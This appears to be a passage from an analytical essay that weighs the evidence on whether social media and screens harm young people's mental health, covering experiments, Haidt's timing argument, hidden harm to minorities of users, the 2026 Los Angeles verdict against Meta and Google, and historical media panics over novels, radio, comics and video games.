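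Leaving out the laboratory sessions makes sense if the question is whether people should cut down, but dividing the other trials at two weeks is harder to defend. Even so, Ferguson's data do not show that cutting down has no effect. Ferguson set d = 0.21 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, and Jané's interval for the longer trials extends well beyond it. Jané also estimates that the true effects of such trials range from −0.30 to 0.65, so some ways of cutting down could help considerably while others do harm.

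Later analyses have not settled the question. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants (average age 24) and found that symptoms of depression fell by 0.25 standard deviations. Another analysis, described in PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, included only trials of complete abstinence and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

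The two results may be compatible, because giving up an app entirely also means losing contact with friends. May and colleagues found that limiting use had twice as large an effect as abstaining, although the difference could be due to chance. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which people either used their phones for an hour less each day or gave them up for a week. Both groups improved, but four months later the benefits were stronger among those who had cut down.

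Neither of these two analyses found the better results in longer trials that the withdrawal theory predicts. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025) found benefits only in trials of a week or more, but it reused Ferguson's disputed figures. The texts in the phone experiment also count against the theory, because the group with the block was in a better mood than the waiting group over the first two weeks, when withdrawal should have worsened its mood. Withdrawal could still affect a minority of very heavy users.

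Haidt and Rausch (2024), in *An Overview of Social Media Experiments on Anxiety, Depression, and Well-Being*, also counted results across 17 trials. Of 26 results for depression and anxiety, 16 showed a statistically significant benefit from cutting down and none showed significant harm. They rightly argue that chance could hardly produce such one-sided results. But two other alternatives to a real effect are more plausible than chance. Expectations would push nearly every trial in the same direction, and journals may be less likely to publish trials that find nothing.

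Allcott and colleagues studied far more people than most of these trials did and found a much smaller effect. The seven earlier experiments they considered comparable had an average effect of 0.11, about twice their own. Small trials may exaggerate the benefit, but the large ones may also understate it, because participants gave up only one app and mostly switched to others.

### Quitting together

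None of the 17 trials focused on adolescents below college age or had a whole school or group of friends quit together. Haidt and Rausch consider this a serious gap. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may miss invitations and jokes, but if all her classmates quit too, they would have to make plans another way. If so, trials of individuals underestimate what a group would gain.

Facebook's early expansion provides a partial test. In 2004 and 2005 the site opened to one group of American colleges after another, so many students at a college could join at about the same time. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that were still waiting. If distress rose by three points at colleges with Facebook and by one point at those without it, for example, the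 method would attribute the extra two points to Facebook.

Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, according to Allcott and colleagues' summary of a study by Braghieri and colleagues. The study also found that more students said poor mental health had harmed their academic work, and its evidence suggests that Facebook encouraged students to compare themselves unfavorably with others. The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed equally at colleges that had it and colleges that did not yet have it. This assumption is open to doubt because Facebook began at Harvard and reached elite colleges early.

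The effect is about 40% larger than that of leaving Facebook in 2020, as one would expect if effects on whole groups matter. But Facebook had changed too much by 2020 for the comparison to be very informative. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had no content feed or general photo sharing. It could have been less harmful than Instagram is now, or harmful in a different way.

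School phone bans also affect friends together, but only during the school day. Haidt and Rausch wrote in 2024 that no state or school district had randomly chosen some schools to go phone-free while others kept their existing policies. Most studies measured academic results, and only a few looked at mental health. Many of the "bans" only told students not to use phones in class, so a study might have found no benefit because students kept using them.

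Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media, which took effect in December 2025, covers whole groups of friends at all hours, so it is closer to what Haidt proposes than any of the trials are. But it began across the whole country at once, which left no Australians of the same age as a comparison group. Researchers can compare changes among 15-year-olds with changes among 17-year-olds, but the older group may also be affected if their younger friends leave the apps. Children who evade the limit would make its effect look smaller.

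In Britain, Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) tested three kinds of social media restriction on 13- to 17-year-olds, including a 15-minute daily limit. According to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, families found an overnight curfew easiest to keep to and reported better sleep most consistently with it. Savanta's study was qualitative, so it records what families noticed and cannot show the size of the average effect. The UK government passed a social media ban for under-16s in June 2026 and plans full enforcement from spring 2027.

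### The argument from timing

Haidt bases his case on timing as well as experiments. *The Anxious Generation*, published in 2024, argues that phones replaced play in children's lives between about 2010 and 2015, and that this was the main cause of a rise in anxiety, depression and self-harm, especially among girls. Haidt concedes that the research has problems, but in a passage quoted by the magazine Reason, he says nothing else "can explain the relatively synchronous international timing" of the decline in mental health.

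If teenagers' mental health did worsen in many countries at once, that would be evidence against purely local causes, such as a change in American schools. It would not show that phones were the cause, because anything else that spread internationally in those years could also explain it. The lack of a convincing alternative explanation doesn't show that phones are responsible either, since several smaller causes could have acted together.

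Candice Odgers doubts that the international pattern exists. In a debate with Haidt excerpted in Techdirt's *Jonathan Haidt’s Claims On Kids & Tech Crumble Under Scrutiny* (2024), Odgers said that trends vary greatly between countries and that symptoms and suicide rates have generally been declining in Europe, Canada and Australia. Someone who picks particular measures and years can find increases. Odgers warned against looking at trend lines first and then filling in an explanation. Haidt replied that a researcher can discover something without starting from a hypothesis. That is true, but the explanation then needs to be tested on different data.

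One test is whether well-being falls as social media spreads through a country. In *Panic First, Evidence Later*, a collection of criticisms of Haidt, Grimes and Ohakpougwu (2026) cite a study of Facebook's adoption in 72 countries that found no consistent association with well-being. This is evidence against the idea that social media makes people unhappy wherever it arrives, but weaker evidence against Haidt's claim that it harms girls, because harm to a small group may not show up in a national average.

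Changes in diagnosis could also make mental illness appear to become more common. If doctors begin asking every teenager about depression, they will record more cases even if no more teenagers are depressed. But this cannot explain worsening mental health in surveys that ask people the same questions every year, because doctors' habits do not directly change the answers. Allcott and colleagues cite a survey in which psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Young people may, however, have become more willing to admit to distress.

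Leaving Instagram gave people of that age a benefit about 17% as large as this decline. This doesn't show that Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because the participants left for a few weeks and mostly switched to other apps, while their friends stayed. Haidt's claim is about what happened when a whole generation joined.

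## Can small average effects hide serious harm?

Surveys and experiments mostly find that screens make little difference to average well-being. The average effect could be small because screens do almost nothing to anyone, or because they do a lot of harm to a few people.

Suppose half of a population uses an app that lowers the well-being of 5% of its users by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. That loss would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 16th percentile. On average, users are then 0.05 standard deviations worse off than non-users (5% × 1), so d = 0.05. For two groups of equal size, r is about half of d, or 0.025, and the variance explained is about 0.06%. That is less than a sixth of the 0.4% in the Oxford headline, even though 50,000 of every million users have lost a full standard deviation.

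The same average could also come from an app that makes every user slightly less happy, or from one that hurts many people and helps others.

| Effect of the app | Average loss | Users per million who lose a full standard deviation | Users per million with very low well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 22,800 |
| Every user loses 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 25,600 |
| 5% lose 1 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 29,500 |
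| 10% lose 1 and 5% gain 1 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 35,300 |

"Very low" here means more than two standard deviations below the average score for non-users. The figures assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the app affects happy and unhappy people equally.

A researcher who knows only the average cannot tell which of the three harmful apps produced it. The spread of scores could help, because an app that hurts only some users pushes their scores away from everyone else's. But if the app makes 5% of users score one standard deviation lower, the variance rises by less than 5%. An experiment would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

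The example shows only that hidden harm is possible. Someone could use the same argument to claim that potatoes ruin the lives of 5% of the people who eat them. Anyone making the argument needs evidence that a badly harmed group exists.

### Effects on one adolescent at a time

Patti Valkenburg and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam look for such groups by questioning the same adolescents many times and estimating the effect of social media on each one. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues asked adolescents for reports six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46% of the adolescents felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. An average would have hidden the 10%. However, feeling worse for an hour is a much smaller harm than the one in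 the example, and each adolescent gave at most 42 reports, so the individual estimates are rough.

A longer study from the same group, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2026), found more harm. It analyzed 44,211 daily diary entries from 479 Dutch adolescents over 100 days. Social media had consistently negative effects across well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends for 60% of them, and a mixture of harms and benefits for another 13.6%. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none.

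The share of adolescents who do worse therefore went from 10% to 60% when the researchers changed the period, outcomes and kinds of use they studied. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many adolescents social media seriously harms, because both include adolescents with any negative effect, however small. If most adolescents feel a little worse on days when they use these apps more, that is closer to the small uniform effect than to serious harm in a hidden 5%. Adolescents may also scroll more because they are having a bad day.

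The example assumes that the same 5% of users remain vulnerable. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, tested this with 297 Dutch adolescents, who answered up to 126 short questionnaires over three weeks and again six months later. Social media's effect on an adolescent in the first period correlated only 0.05 to 0.25 with its effect in the second, so the adolescents affected worst in the first period were often not those affected worst in the second. Some of this instability is probably noise, since participants completed an average of 97 questionnaires in the first period and 73 in the second. The first Dutch COVID-19 lockdown also fell between the two periods and may have changed how social media affected adolescents who could not see their friends.

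If vulnerability does shift from person to person, more people are harmed at some point, but each for a shorter time. If an app hurts a random 5% of its users in each half-year, after five years it will have hurt about 40% of them at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A school that offered help only to the pupils it identified as vulnerable in September would miss most of those who had trouble in spring.

### Harm that begins at high doses

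Harm may also depend on the amount of use. In the Ontario survey, a quarter of students spent at least five hours a day on social media. If that lowered their well-being by 0.2 standard deviations and lighter use had no effect, the average loss across all students would again be 0.05 standard deviations. A straight line fitted to the data would wrongly show the same small benefit from cutting use from two hours to one as from five hours to four.

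Some evidence fits this kind of curve. The Melbourne and London studies found more depression among the heaviest users, and the large Australian study found the best well-being among moderate users at many ages. *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* followed American adolescents for three years and sorted them into four or five groups by how their screen time changed. Social media use was linked with depression, especially in the high-use groups, but not with anxiety. If heavy use causes the depression, a limit aimed at heavy users could bring most of the benefit of a general limit.

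### Addictive use and suicidal behavior

The strongest evidence for a group at serious risk comes from *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, the 2025 study of American children, which grouped them by how their reported addictive use changed over time. Compared with children whose addictive use of social media stayed low, the risk of suicidal behavior was 2.14 times as high among those whose addictive use increased (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85) and 2.39 times as high among those whose addictive use reached a high peak (1.66 to 3.43).

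Critics of relying on small average effects are right that a tiny correlation can accompany a doubled risk of serious harm. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time*, about 5% of participants showed suicidal behavior, including preparations as well as attempts, in the fourth year. About 40% had high or increasing addictive use of social media. If their risk was 2.2 times that of the others, roughly 7.4% of them and 3.4% of the others showed suicidal behavior. The correlation between addictive use and suicidal behavior would then be about 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variance.

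But 40% of children is too many to call a small hidden minority, and about 93% of that group showed no suicidal behavior. The questionnaire also counted playing video games to forget problems as a sign of addictive use, so troubled children would tend to score higher.

The study also cannot establish that the addictive use came before the suicidal behavior, because the answers about addictive use came from the second, third and fourth years, and the suicidal behavior from the fourth. The researchers measured total screen time at the start, when the children were about ten, so the absence of a link between screen time and suicidal behavior is weak evidence that hours don't matter at fourteen. The study's lead author, Yunyu Xiao, nevertheless concluded that policy should move away from general limits on screen time.

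In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use*, Amy Orben suggested that poor self-control could lead to both trouble with screens and worse mental health. Christopher Ferguson called overuse a possible "red flag" for stress elsewhere in a child's life, and said the study gave no reason to think removing screens would solve it.

### When unhappy people become heavy users

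Selection alone could double the apparent risk of depression among heavy users. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teenagers are depressed for reasons unrelated to screens, and 40% of them become heavy users, compared with 20% of the other 900. Of the 220 heavy users, 40 are depressed (18%), compared with 60 of the 780 lighter users (8%). Heavy users have more than twice the rate of depression, even though screen use caused none of it.

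However, the evidence that depressed teenagers use more social media is mixed. In *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025) assessed 479 adolescents for depression and then followed them daily for 100 days. The 17% who were clinically depressed posted as often and scrolled for as long as the others, but reported feeling twice as insecure. *Reciprocal Relationships between Trajectories of Depressive Symptoms and Screen Media Use* also found no substantial link over time between screen use and depressive symptoms.

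These results are evidence against the simplest version of the selection argument, that unhappy people spend more hours online. Unhappiness could still lead to addictive use, which the 2025 study measured and which depends on why people use an app as well as for how long. Janssen and colleagues' results also suggest that an hour of scrolling may be worse for a depressed girl than for a friend who isn't depressed. If so, comparing their hours would miss the harm.

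A product that attracts people who are already distressed can still make them worse off. A casino, for example, may attract desperate people and leave them poorer. To find out whether an app does the same, experimenters would have to recruit distressed heavy users and randomly assign some of them to cut down. The trial in which distressed young people limited social media to an hour a day came close to this design, and those who cut down improved.

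### How much companies depend on their heaviest users

Researchers have estimated how much of the gambling and alcohol business comes from people with problems. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers, who were at most about 1% of adults, accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines, with a plausible range of 22% to 60%. In England, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the 4% of people who drank at harmful levels consumed about 30% of all alcohol but provided 23% of the industry's revenue, because heavy drinkers tend to buy cheaper drinks.

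Some games show a similar pattern. Loot boxes are random rewards that players pay for, and Close and colleagues reported in 2021 that the top 5% of spenders provided about half of the revenue from them. Spending correlated with problem gambling scores at 0.34 and hardly at all with income (0.02), so the biggest spenders were not simply the richest players. Makers of games that charge everyone the same price gain nothing directly from a buyer who cannot stop playing.

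Comparable figures are much harder to find for food and social media. A food company's sales records don't show which customers would score positive on the Yale Food Addiction Scale, and social media companies hold the best records of who uses their apps the longest. But consumption can't become as concentrated as it does in gambling, because people can eat only so much and a day has only 24 hours. If the average user spends two hours a day on an app and the top 5% spend ten, that 5% accounts for a quarter of the total time. This is only a rough guide to their share of advertising revenue, which also depends on how much advertisers will pay to reach each person.

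Heavy users can account for a large share of a product's sales without being harmed, as keen readers do with books. But their share indicates how much a company would lose if they cut down. On the Australian estimate, curing problem gambling could cost the owners of gaming machines about 40% of their takings, which gives them a strong reason to resist measures that work.

### The verdict in Los Angeles

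On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent toward a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley G.M. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, withdrew from family and friends, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%.

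Section 230, a provision of US law, shields companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked the design of the apps, including endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and filters that alter faces. They also produced an internal Meta memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. The companies pointed to medical records that described abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems.

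The jurors had to decide only whether the companies were a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether they had created them. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so the jury could accept that she had suffered at home and still find the companies liable. According to Scientific American's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark social media addiction case*, the companies argued that their platforms were safe for most young people. The verdict could be correct even if that is true, because the jury did not have to decide how the apps affect most users.

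Population studies can't show much about whether social media harmed a particular plaintiff. In the Melbourne study, heavy users were 1.29 times as likely as lighter users to have high depressive symptoms. If social media caused that whole difference, about 22 of every 100 heavy users with such symptoms would not have had them if they had used it less (0.29 / 1.29). The other 78 would have had them anyway, and the study can't show which group a plaintiff belongs to. A jury has to rely on the plaintiff's own history, which can be convincing but can't show how the plaintiff would have fared with less social media.

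Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), by Mike Masnick, attacks the science behind the verdicts, relying largely on the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi. Nesi thinks "addiction" is the wrong word for the vast majority of users but may be right for a small number who are severely impaired and cannot stop. Her view is a good argument against treating every child with a phone as an addict, but it does little to weaken the verdict, because Kaley could be one of those few. Nesi even argues that reserving the word for such people strengthens the case for holding companies responsible. Masnick's objection works better against bans that cover everyone, since these also take social media away from people it helps.

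In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused the companies a new trial. The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) quotes her ruling that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design, regardless of its content, had harmed the plaintiff. Such a ruling means the jury had enough evidence to reach its conclusion, but it doesn't establish that scientists agree. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta says the case improperly gets around Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech, so the appeals may be decided on legal questions without addressing the evidence of harm.

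Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. No second verdict has followed in the Los Angeles proceedings. The next plaintiff, a Florida minor, settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta in July without payment, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*. Two more teenagers were due to have a joint trial in November, but all four companies settled with them. Snap did so on the day Claims Journal published *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). Meta's settlement with 47 states, described in PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), had already ended a federal trial in August.

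The law professor Gregory Dickinson told Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, that the companies had decent defenses, particularly on causation, but were settling even cases they might win because they feared a massive verdict. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, compared bellwether trials to statistical sampling and complained that settlements remove cases from the sample. Even a complete set of verdicts would not measure average harm, because users who were not harmed have no reason to sue. The California proceedings include more than 3,000 cases, and every plaintiff is there because someone believes that social media harmed them.

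## What past alarms about new media can tell us

Sceptics of screen-time harms often point out that parents, doctors and lawmakers were once just as sure that novels, radio, comic books and video games were harming the young, and that most of those fears now look foolish. The strength of this argument depends partly on whether anyone ever showed the fears to be wrong.

### Novels and radio

Novel-reading became popular in England in the second half of the 18th century, and critics warned that it was corrupting readers, especially young women. *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th-Century in England* (Vogrinčič, 2008) divides the complaints into two kinds. Some critics thought novels gave readers false ideas of love, which they would then act on. Others said the habit itself wasted time and damaged eyesight and posture. Critics compared novels to a drug and compared the libraries that lent them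 out to brothels and gin shops.

Critics of novels relied mostly on anecdotes about readers who ran away, and nobody counted the readers who stayed at home. A magazine reported in 1771 that "the lovely Flavia" had left a faithful lover and ended up in London in a tawdry silk gown. The writer Elizabeth Montagu blamed novels when an acquaintance ran away to Holland with a married earl.

History Today's *The Media's First Moral Panic* reports that elsewhere in Europe, people blamed a spate of suicides on Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers gave prominent coverage to one, and he named the pattern the Werther effect. His finding suggests that it was reasonable to worry about imitation, though it doesn't show that Goethe's novel caused any suicides.

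Radio spread much faster, from 1.5 million American-owned sets in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She wrote that many children consumed these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink" (quoted in Orben, 2020, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*). Similarly, the 2025 American study of addictive screen use put about half of its children in the high group for mobile phones.

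Preston also found that children who consumed more crime drama were more nervous and had more trouble eating and sleeping. But nervous children may have been more drawn to the dramas, or trouble at home may have caused both. No later study settled the question, but adults stopped worrying about radio. Orben thinks many parents today would be delighted if their children swapped their phones for radio plays.

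### Comic books

In the early 1950s, American publishers regularly produced more than 600 comic book titles and sold nearly a billion copies a year. Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that crime comics corrupted children, and he wanted the government to restrict sales to young people. His definition of a crime comic included *Superman* and even stories in which cartoon animals hit each other.

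Wertham relied on case studies of troubled children, which could not have supported this conclusion even if he had reported every case accurately. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, more than 90% of American children read comics, so nearly every delinquent would have read them even if they had no effect.

Wertham also reported his cases inaccurately. His papers became widely available to researchers in 2010, and Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, compared the case notes with his book. One 15-year-old, Carlisle, appears in the book as what seem to be five different boys. Wertham left out Carlisle's remark that films had taught him about robbery.

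Wertham described another boy, on probation for sexually abusing a younger child, as especially devoted to *Batman*. According to the notes, the boy preferred *Superman* and war comics, and the other child had previously assaulted him. Wertham also blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old girl he had never met, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home. Tilley found many such changes, but wrote in a 2013 Boing Boing essay that some of the evidence was unaltered.

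Wertham was the best-known critic of comics but had many allies, including teachers, judges and parents' groups. After televised Senate hearings in 1954, publishers adopted a strict code of their own. *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), published by the CBLDF, a group that defends comics against censorship, says the code nearly destroyed horror and crime comics. Youth violence remained a problem, and people later blamed television and then video games. The continued violence is only weak evidence against Wertham, since the code could have reduced violence slightly while other causes increased it.

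Some critics faulted Wertham's methods at the time, as Comics Beat's *The Legal View Wertham Was Right* points out. But Tilley didn't publish the proof until 2012, when hardly anyone still feared comics. Her evidence discredits much of Wertham's case, but it doesn't show that comics were harmless.

### Violent video games

Researchers have studied violent games far more thoroughly. Those who expect harm mostly rely on the General Aggression Model, the theory that repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily and aggressive behavior more likely as a result. In 2015 the American Psychological Association linked violent games to aggression, though not to violent crime. Two years later its media psychology division urged officials and journalists to stop linking games to serious real-world aggression, according to Washington State Magazine's *The evidence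 that video game violence leads to real world aggression*.

*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined studies that followed young people over time. The table compares its results with Prescott and colleagues' 2018 analysis of such studies. It also compares them with an estimate, based on one-time surveys, that *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) took from earlier research.

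| Evidence | Correlation between violent games and aggression |
|---|---|
| 37 one-time surveys, 29,113 people | 0.21 |
| Studies over time, Prescott and colleagues | 0.078 |
| 28 samples followed over time, Drummond and colleagues | 0.059 |
| The ten best-designed of those 28 | 0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.034) |

The one-time surveys give a higher figure partly because aggressive children may choose violent games. Most studies that follow children over time adjust for how aggressive they were at the start. Drummond and colleagues also found slightly smaller effects in longer studies, which is evidence against harm building up over the years.

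Their correlation of 0.059 explains about 0.35% of the variance, close to the 0.4% in the Oxford headline about screens. They had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support the theory. One reviewer wanted the threshold at about 0.04 and another at about 0.20. As with screens, a correlation of 0.06 could still matter in practice, but it could also come from poor measurement. Studies with standardized measures of aggression averaged 0.026, and the others averaged 0.113.

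Laboratory experiments have a similar problem. In the most common test of aggression, participants choose the volume and length of a blast of noise that an opponent will hear. Przybylski and Weinstein note that researchers have used the test in more than 125 papers and scored it in more than 155 ways. With so many options, a researcher can easily find one that gives the expected result.

Przybylski and Weinstein therefore published their analysis plan in advance. They asked 1,004 British teenagers which games they played, used official ratings to identify the violent ones, and asked carers to report on the teenagers' aggressive behavior. They found no link between violent games and aggression. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalyzed their data with a different measure of violent content and fewer adjustments, and found one. The original study had adjusted for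 the teenagers' general aggressiveness, which may have removed part of the effect.

Players may also bias the results in the games' favor. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some participants that the researchers wanted to confirm that violent games increase aggression. Habitual players who heard this appeared less aggressive than habitual players who heard that the researchers expected no effect.

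The argument continued in 2026 over a two-year study of Czech adolescents. In *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026), Teng and Bushman reanalyzed the data and found that adolescents who played violent games more than others did were more aggressive. But adolescents tended to be less aggressive when they played violent games more than they usually did. The original researchers, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, replied in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026) that Teng and Bushman treat nearly any result as compatible with the General Aggression Model, which would make the model impossible to test. They also acknowledged that some of their results depended on how they scored violent play.

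The two camps disagree less about the numbers than their conclusions suggest. *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games* compared the main meta-analyses and concluded that they all point to an increase in aggression in the vast majority of settings, though almost always a very small one. This falls far short of showing that games cause mass shootings. But nobody has ruled out a small effect on everyday aggression, so the research has refuted only the more extreme fears.

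### Why research starts again with each medium

Orben compares researchers in this field to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever, and describes a cycle with four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and adults link it to some other worrying change, such as rising delinquency or depression.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain attention by promising to act, and ask scientists to find the answers.
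3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists study the technology almost from scratch.
4. **No progress; new panic.** The evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology appears, and attention moves to that.

Researchers start over with each new medium because they organize their work around the device that worries people and have no general theory of how media affect children. Findings about radio serials therefore have no obvious bearing on video games. Researchers usually begin by treating a new medium as if all of its content affected all children alike. Later they distinguish between kinds of content and kinds of children, and examine whether troubled children seek the medium out. Radio researchers, for example, were examining whether a child's age made a difference by 1941.

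The disputes over games and social media fit this description well. In both, researchers argue about excessive adjustment, flexible analysis and whether a correlation below 0.10 matters. Przybylski and Ferguson have also been prominent sceptics in both debates. Orben suggests studying particular uses, such as communicating indirectly through posts, because findings about a use could carry over to the next technology that offers it.

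The cycle explains why alarm recurs and why science is slow to resolve it, but it does not show that any particular alarm is false. Orben expects a seriously harmful technology to appear sooner or later. Calling an alarm a "moral panic", as critics have done with the concern behind *The Anxious Generation*, does not show that it is false either. The term means public alarm out of proportion to the evidence for the threat, so anyone who uses it has to assess that evidence first.

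### "They said that about novels too"

This reply is a prediction about a new case based on a group of similar past cases, known as a reference class. It depends on the assumptions that the earlier fears were false and that the new product belongs in the same class as the old ones.

The first assumption is only partly true. The most dramatic predictions failed. Novels did not destroy English society, and few people now think radio plays make children ill. But people mostly forgot the milder fears without testing them. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Alarm may therefore fade as a generation grows up with a product, even a harmful one. For example, many people who grew up among smokers thought smoking was normal.

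The second assumption is weaker still for a personalized feed. A novel is the same for every reader, and it ends. An 18th-century publisher could see which books sold, but not the page at which each reader lost interest. A feed's software records what each viewer watches or skips and uses that to choose the next video, and the feed never runs out. Publishers also gave readers what they would pay for, so commercial pressure is not new. And in Gunschera and colleagues' experiments, people worked about as hard for Netflix, where episodes end, as for TikTok. The differences between novels and feeds don't prove that feeds are harmful, but they make the novel's record a poor guide to whether feeds are safe.

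Someone who worries about feeds could instead compare them with products whose makers profit when customers find it hard to stop, such as cigarettes, slot machines and prescription opioids. Alarm about all three proved justified. Slot machines are the closest comparison because they contain no drug and deliver quick, unpredictable rewards. But they also take players' money, which causes much of their harm. Both this comparison and the one with past media alarms are suspect, because the people who choose the examples already know how they turned out.

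In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases, collected mostly from critics of regulation, that had been called false alarms about health or the environment. In about a third the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unclear. Only four were definite false alarms, including one over saccharin.

That does not mean false alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that there was no such risk. They left out the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no regulator had acted on it. We can also learn little about media from their cases. But the cases show that people often call an alarm false when the danger is real or nobody yet knows whether it is.

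### How much an alarm is worth as evidence

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new products are seriously harmful, and that people raise alarms about all 20 and about 72 of the 80 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new products | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Products that cause alarm | 20 | 72 | 21.7% |
| Products that cause no alarm | 0 | 8 | 0% |

If people raise the alarm about every harmful product and nine in ten harmless ones, an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. This raises the probability of harm from 20% to just under 22%. If people raised the alarm about only one harmless product in ten, the probability would rise to 71% (20 of every 28 products that caused alarm). The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often people raise the alarm about harmful products than about harmless ones.

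The long history of false alarms is therefore a good reason to give little weight to alarm alone. But ignoring the alarm would only return the estimate to 20%. To lower it further, a sceptic would need evidence that fewer than 20% of products are harmful. Earlier media provide some, because people would probably have noticed if novels or radio had done enormous damage. They provide much less evidence about harms as small or as concentrated as those now in dispute.

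Some alarms deserve more weight than others. Mazur reviewed 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from DDT to fluoridated water, for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Mazur considered who first raised the alarm, what biases its main supporters had and how the media covered it.

Direct tests of a product can be far more informative than the history of past alarms. Suppose a trial would find harm in eight of ten harmful products and wrongly find it in one of ten harmless ones. A positive result would multiply the odds of harm by eight, raising the probability from about 22% to 69%.

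## Who pays for the research, and does it matter?

A trial can change the probability of harm only if the people running it would have reported either result. Many researchers who study food and screens, and many of the organizations that fund them, would benefit from a particular answer. Such an interest can affect the evidence in six ways:

- **Choice of question:** a soft drink company funds studies of exercise and obesity, and nobody studies the drinks.
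- **Design:** researchers test a product for two weeks, although the harm would take two years to appear.
- **Access to data:** only a company's staff can see how people use its app, so outsiders need permission to study it.
- **Suppression:** a sponsor stops a study or keeps the results private.
- **Interpretation:** researchers describe the same small effect as trivial or as alarming.
- **Failure to disclose:** readers don't learn that they should look for the other five.

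Most of the ways funders can influence research require no dishonesty. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that a company can influence a field simply by supporting scientists whose topics and methods already suit the company.

### Why a sponsor's name does not refute a result

Suppose again that 20 of every 100 products are harmful, and that somebody runs a trial of each.

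| Who runs the trials | Harmful products that pass | Harmless products that pass | Chance that a product that passes is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent team | 4 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 5% |
| A company that chooses a lenient test | 10 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 12% |
| A company that would report "no harm" regardless | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20% |

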